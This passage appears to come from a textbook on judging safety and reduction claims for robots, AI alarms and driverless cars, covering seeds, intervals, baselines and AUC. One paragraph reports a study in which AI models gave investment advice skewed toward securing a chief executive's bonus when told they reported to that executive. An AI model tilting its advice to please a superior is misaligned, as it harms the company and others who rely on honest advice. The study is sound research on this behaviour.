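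Verma accepts a single seed for some measurements if the variation within the trial is small. The example is a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model predict several words ahead, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The number of accepted words varied little between prompts, and the result changed by only 1.6 points when the output was made more or less random. Verma therefore considered the figure accurate to about 2 points without a second seed. The book rejects the same argument for a 2-point accuracy gain from training and for any claim that a method is stable across runs.

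The argument is sound for a property of one finished system. It does not show that a newly trained system would behave the same way, since two systems can each give steady results and still differ from each other. Among Cowling's Diffusion Policy models, the seed that never succeeded with 100 demonstrations was the better one with 200, succeeding 7 times out of 10 while the other succeeded 3 times. When Cowling retested that better model six days later, it succeeded only twice. A study with one seed could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the method.

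A company can use test trips to choose one robot from several, but it needs new trips to measure how safe the chosen robot is. If five robots all had a true collision rate of 1% and each made 200 trips, there would be a 51% chance that at least one finished without a collision, even though it was no safer than the others.

The exemption ends when a software update retrains the alarm with a new seed, because this produces a different alarm even with the same data and settings. Fixing the seed helps a team reproduce its result, though Agarwal and colleagues note that some hardware and software introduce randomness that a seed does not control. Verma describes a figure that nobody could reproduce until they found that a software library had changed, and recommends recording the version of every component. Fixing the seed and recording versions do not show how well the method would work with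 other seeds.

A single seed can still expose a problem. If one training run produces an alarm that ignores cyclists, the method can produce such alarms, even if the average over other seeds is good. Training with more seeds would show how often this happens.

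## Reporting a reduction against a baseline

In the invented simulation test, the delivery robot had 4 collisions in 1,000 trips and the baseline had 10. The team can describe this result in two ways:

relative reduction = 1 − (new rate ÷ baseline rate) = 1 − 0.4% ÷ 1.0% = 60%

absolute reduction = baseline rate − new rate = 1.0% − 0.4% = 0.6 percentage points

The second figure means one collision fewer in every 167 trips.

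Both figures need an interval. A ratio of two rates can't fall below 0 but can rise without limit, so statisticians usually calculate its interval on a logarithmic scale. If two systems have a and b collisions in n trips each, then

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/n)

For 4 and 10 collisions in 1,000 trips each, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.59. The logarithm of the ratio, 0.4, is −0.92, and subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −2.07 and 0.24. These correspond to ratios of 0.13 and 1.27, so the 95% interval runs from 87% fewer collisions to 27% more. An exact method, based on how the 14 collisions are split between the two systems, gives 91% fewer to 39% more. The interval for the absolute reduction runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer to 0.1 more.

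The result could therefore be luck. If the two systems were equally safe, their 14 collisions would split at least as unevenly as 10 and 4 about 18% of the time. If the true rates are 1% and 0.4%, the team needs about 3,000 trips per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All these calculations treat the trips as independent, so the intervals are too narrow if some training seeds produce safer robots than others.

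### Giving the rates beside the percentage

A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 250,000. The percentage also depends on which outcome the team counts. Collisions fell by 60%, but trips without a collision rose from 99.0% to 99.6%, a relative increase of only 0.6%.

Medicine has long had this problem. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2006), in *Ratio measures in leading medical journals*, reviewed 222 articles from six leading journals whose abstracts reported a relative risk or a similar ratio. In 68% of the articles, the abstract did not give the risks underlying the first ratio it reported. About half of those articles gave the risks elsewhere in the text, and the rest did not give them at all. In 29 articles, the reviewers could not calculate the risks from the published data. Because they had chosen journals known for their quality and study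 designs for which the risks should have been easy to calculate, they thought reporting elsewhere was probably no better.

The omission matters because doctors, policy makers and patients in the cited experiments found the same effect more impressive when it was reported as a relative change than as an absolute one.

Absolute figures can also make an important effect look small. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the five-year risk of death from 4% to 3% in fairly healthy people. Most doctors would consider this important, but many patients might dismiss a change of one percentage point. Calling it a "25% reduction" doesn't solve the problem, because a fall from 0.004% to 0.003% is also a 25% reduction. Schwartz and colleagues suggest showing readers the absolute effects of other treatments, so they learn what a large effect looks like.

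They recommend putting the two risks next to the ratio and its interval. For the robot, that would be: "The new system had fewer collisions than the baseline (0.4% v 1.0% of 1,000 trips each; ratio 0.40, 95% interval 0.13 to 1.27)." This takes one line and shows that the difference is uncertain.

### When the baseline is close to zero

Suppose the team had tested on easy routes, where the baseline had two collisions and the new robot had none. The relative reduction would be 100%. The logarithmic formula fails because it divides by zero, but the exact method still works. Its interval extends to a ratio of 5.3, so the new robot could have five times as many collisions as the baseline in the long run.

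In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked AI models for investment advice at an invented company, where cutting the investment could secure the chief executive's bonus. Models told that they reported to the chief executive recommended larger cuts when the bonus was at stake. Models told that they reported to an outside auditor also recommended larger cuts, but the increase was smaller. The difference between these two increases was the effect of the reporting relationship.

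The researchers then told the models to identify conflicts of interest before giving advice. In three models, this reduced the effect of the reporting relationship by 75%, but the 90% interval ran from about −90% to 256%. At the low end the effect nearly doubles, and at the high end it reverses and becomes larger than before. The interval is this wide because the effect without the instruction was only about 6 percentage points, and some bootstrap rounds put it near zero. Dividing by a number near zero gives extreme percentages.

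So and Imas consider the absolute change the more stable summary. It was 4.3 points, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 10.4. This interval also includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the instruction worked, but it is easy to interpret. Dividing the 4.3 points by the difference between the shifts under the chief executive and the auditor gives a 75% reduction, while dividing by the whole shift under the chief executive, about 13 points, gives 33%. A reader who sees only the percentages can't tell that they describe the same change.

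Reductions of 100% also appear in real safety statistics. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. Up to June 2026, its cars had 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area. Multiplying the benchmark rates by Waymo's mileage shows how different these three results are:

| City | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Observed | Chance of observing none at the human rate |
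|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | about 10 | 0 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | about 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta area | about 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence of a reduction, but the one from Atlanta is weak.

The remedy is to report the counts and to test in conditions where the baseline fails often enough to measure. The delivery robot's team chose hard routes to make failures more frequent, though 10 collisions are still few.

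### Choosing and tuning the baseline

Suppose the team had also tested the baseline robot at a lower top speed, and it had 5 collisions.

| Baseline | Collisions in 1,000 trips | Relative reduction | 95% interval | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 | 60% | 87% fewer to 27% more | 0.6 points |
| Lower speed | 5 | 20% | 78% fewer to 197% more | 0.1 points |

The new robot's result is the same in both rows. Modest reductions depend much more on the baseline than very large ones do. If the baseline's rate halves, a 60% reduction becomes 20% and a 50% reduction disappears, but a 90% reduction falls only to 80%.

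A team that tests several baselines and reports only the weakest can also benefit from luck. Suppose five baselines and the new robot all have a true collision rate of 1% per trip. In 1,000 trips each, they would average 10 collisions, but the worst of the five baselines would typically have about 14. If the new robot had 10, the team could report a 29% reduction against that baseline even though the robot is no safer. The team should report every baseline it tested and compare its robot mainly with the strongest one.

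Unequal tuning causes a similar problem. If a team tries ten settings for its own robot and all ten have a true collision rate of 1%, the best one will have 5 or fewer collisions in 1,000 trips about half the time. That looks like a reduction of at least 50% from a baseline that had 10. Testing the chosen setting on new trips removes this luck, but not the real improvement that tuning can bring. The baseline might have improved as much with the same tuning. Both systems should get the same number of settings to try, on the same training and validation trips.

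A baseline trained only once can also make a reduction look larger than it is. If collision rates vary between seeds by half a percentage point around an average of 1%, as in the earlier example, one unlucky seed could easily give the baseline a rate of 1.5%. A new method that is no better than the old one would then seem to reduce collisions by a third. The baseline therefore needs as many seeds as the new method.

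Copying a baseline's result from another paper saves work, but that paper may have used easier routes or counted collisions differently. Even the unit of counting matters. According to Waymo, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own cars' crashes against the miles those cars drove, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet as safe as the average driver would seem over 70% worse. It is safest to rerun the baseline system on the new test.

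Oh (2026), in *Position*, shows that claims to have beaten the best rival often rest on weak evidence. Oh compared the top models on ten public leaderboards in pairs. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average had a more than trivial lead, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and stayed ahead unless more than a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. On the leaderboard Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, which usually attract the claims of superiority. Testing on more tasks did not help there.

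The robot's team could run a similar check on its routes. If six of the baseline's ten collisions happened at one roundabout where the new robot had none, each system would have had four collisions elsewhere. "Safer at this roundabout" would then describe the result better than "60% fewer collisions". Oh likewise recommends matching the wording of a claim to its evidence, which requires no new experiments.

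#### Simple baselines to include

A complicated method should have to beat simple rules as well as other complicated methods. For a robot and its alarm, a comparison should include:

- the same robot without the alarm or other new component, to show what the addition contributes
- an alarm that sounds at random, as often as the new one does; on the street, where the invented alarm flags about 1% of trips, a random one would catch 1 of 100 dangerous trips instead of 50
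- a rule based on one obvious measurement, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle
- the step-counting clock, if failed and successful episodes can differ in length
- the known accident rate of each route, if the test combines several routes
- a more cautious setting of the old system, such as a lower top speed
- the best earlier method, tuned and tested in the same way

Most of these take little effort. If a simple rule does as well as the new method, the team can use the rule, which is easier to check and maintain.

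### Comparing at equal alarm or completion rates

Any alarm can miss fewer dangers if it sounds more often. If the team lowers the threshold until the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, the robot's alarm misses 25 of 100 dangerous street trips instead of 50. The team could claim to have halved the missed dangers, although it changed only the threshold and the alarm now raises five times as many false alarms. A fair test compares two alarms' recall at the same false alarm rate, or their false alarm rates at the same recall.

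The same applies to collisions. A robot that never leaves the depot has no collisions, which is a 100% reduction. Suppose the new robot finished only 700 of its 1,000 trips because it often stopped and waited for help, while the baseline finished 980. If the baseline had turned down trips at random until it also finished 700, we would expect its 10 collisions to fall to about 7.1. The new robot's 4 collisions are a 44% reduction from that number, and the rest of the apparent 60% reduction came from finishing fewer trips.

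Turning down trips at random is the crudest way to be cautious. For a better comparison, the team can give the baseline a simple stopping rule, such as a minimum distance to obstacles, and adjust the rule until both robots finish the same share of trips. Repeating this for several settings lets the team plot collisions against finished trips for both robots. The new robot is clearly better if it has fewer collisions at every completion rate. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much an unfinished trip matters.

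Robots that abandon trips also drive less, so collisions per kilometre are worth reporting too. However, a robot can lower this rate by driving many extra kilometres on empty streets.

### Why halving the error in AUC misleads

Some papers treat 1 − AUC as an error rate. If the alarm's AUC rises from 0.95 to 0.975, this "error" falls from 0.05 to 0.025, a reduction of 50%. The quantity that halved is the share of pairs, each with one safe and one dangerous trip, in which the safe trip gets the higher score. People who use the alarm never see such pairs, so the reduction doesn't mean that the alarm now makes half as many mistakes.

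What happens to the actual mistakes depends on the threshold. Under the model with equally spread normal scores, an AUC of 0.975 puts the average dangerous trip 2.77 standard deviations above the average safe one, compared with 2.33 before. Recall changes as follows:

| False alarm rate | Recall at AUC 0.95 | Recall at AUC 0.975 | Fall in missed dangerous trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 38% | 20% |
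| 1% | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 5% | 75% | 87% | 48% |
| 25% | 95% | 98% | 64% |

Misses fall by a third at a false alarm rate of 1%, but by only a fifth at the lower rate that a rare danger may require. At the 1% rate, precision on the street rises from 4.8% to 6.3%, so most alarms are still false. These figures would be different for other score distributions.

It is also easy to reduce 1 − AUC by accident. In the earlier example, adding 380 night-time trips through empty streets to the test raised the AUC from 0.95 to 0.975, which halved 1 − AUC without any change to the alarm. The baseline value of 1 − AUC is also close to zero and uncertain. With 20 dangerous trips, the interval for an AUC of 0.95 runs from 0.82 to 0.99, so 1 − AUC could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.18. It is better to report both AUCs, an interval for their difference, and the change in recall at the false alarm rate the team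 intends to use.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

The most recent published comparison of crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), shows how much such choices matter. This preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, studied Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. It included only Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data.

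US companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, but human drivers often don't tell the police about real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted both "yes" and "maybe" and found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles. For the human benchmark, they divided the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas by official mileage estimates. They left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

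| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, 64 compared with about 900,000 for human drivers. The two crashes in Austin give almost no information, since by the logarithmic formula they are compatible with a rate between a quarter of the human rate and four times it.

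Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the four areas, but this hardly affects the overall reduction. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each area lowers the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The definition of a crash matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing all of them with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues were sure a reasonable person would report makes it 88% lower. The judgement behind the 68% reduction is subjective, but they could check it against notes of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. This pattern supports their coding and suggests that they counted more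 of the companies' crashes than the police would have recorded.

#### Two benchmarks for injuries

Waymo's own comparison covers 271 million miles up to June 2026. For crashes with any injury, its relative result is almost the same as that of Teoh and colleagues, but the underlying rates are very different:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
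|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all areas | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 1.21 |
| Waymo, all areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 3.10 |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% | 0.96 |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 6.04 |

Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. The other study used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise a rate of 1.27 only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must have other causes, probably mainly location.

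Mixing the two sources would be a serious mistake. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the benchmark of 1.27 would give a reduction of only 47%.

Part of the fall in injuries comes from empty cars. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026) estimated this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using more severe crashes involving several companies' driverless cars. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, unless the empty trips add to traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

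Jang also found a result that reverses when the definition of a severe crash changes. If a crash counted as severe when either vehicle was towed, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only towing the other vehicle counted, the ratio was 0.34. Companies tow driverless cars whenever the cars can't resume driving by themselves, even after minor damage.

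#### Which human driver

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It is the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes, but it doesn't show how a driverless car compares with a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo has compared its system with a model of an attentive, sober driver in other research, but a crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

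Newer cars are another possible baseline, because many can brake automatically in an emergency. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with the newest models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newest cars had about 14% and 20% fewer claims than the average car. The stronger baseline lowered Waymo's reductions by only two percentage points because they were so large.

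### Carrying a reduction over to another setting

Relative measures often carry over better than absolute ones to places with a different base rate. Suppose the baseline robot has a collision on 1 street trip in 1,000, a tenth of its rate on the hard simulated routes. The absolute reduction of 0.6 points can't apply there, because it would make the collision rate negative. A reduction of 60% is at least possible, and would prevent 60 collisions in 100,000 trips. Applying the simulation's interval gives a range from 87 fewer collisions to 27 more.

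Schwartz and colleagues say only that people often believe ratios carry over in this way. Waymo's injury figures allow a rough test. In Phoenix, its cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 1.95, a reduction of 71%, or 1.39 crashes. In San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71, the same relative reduction would give a Waymo rate of 1.9, and the same absolute reduction would give 5.3. The actual rate was 0.67, so both predictions were too high, but the relative one was much closer. Applying San Francisco's relative reduction of 90% to Phoenix gives a rate of 0.19, which is too low, and applying its absolute reduction gives an impossible −4.1.

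The ratio varied less, but it still varied considerably. Across the five areas, Waymo's rate stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 to 6.71, so the relative reduction was generally larger where the benchmark was higher.

A ratio can also change because the mix of dangers differs from one setting to another. Suppose the new delivery robot prevents 80% of collisions with pedestrians but none of those caused by skidding. If pedestrians are involved in three quarters of the baseline's collisions on the simulated routes, the overall reduction is 60%. On a street where they are involved in a quarter, it is 20%. With enough collisions of each kind, the team could estimate the two reductions separately, then weight each by the share of baseline collisions it expects of that kind on the street.
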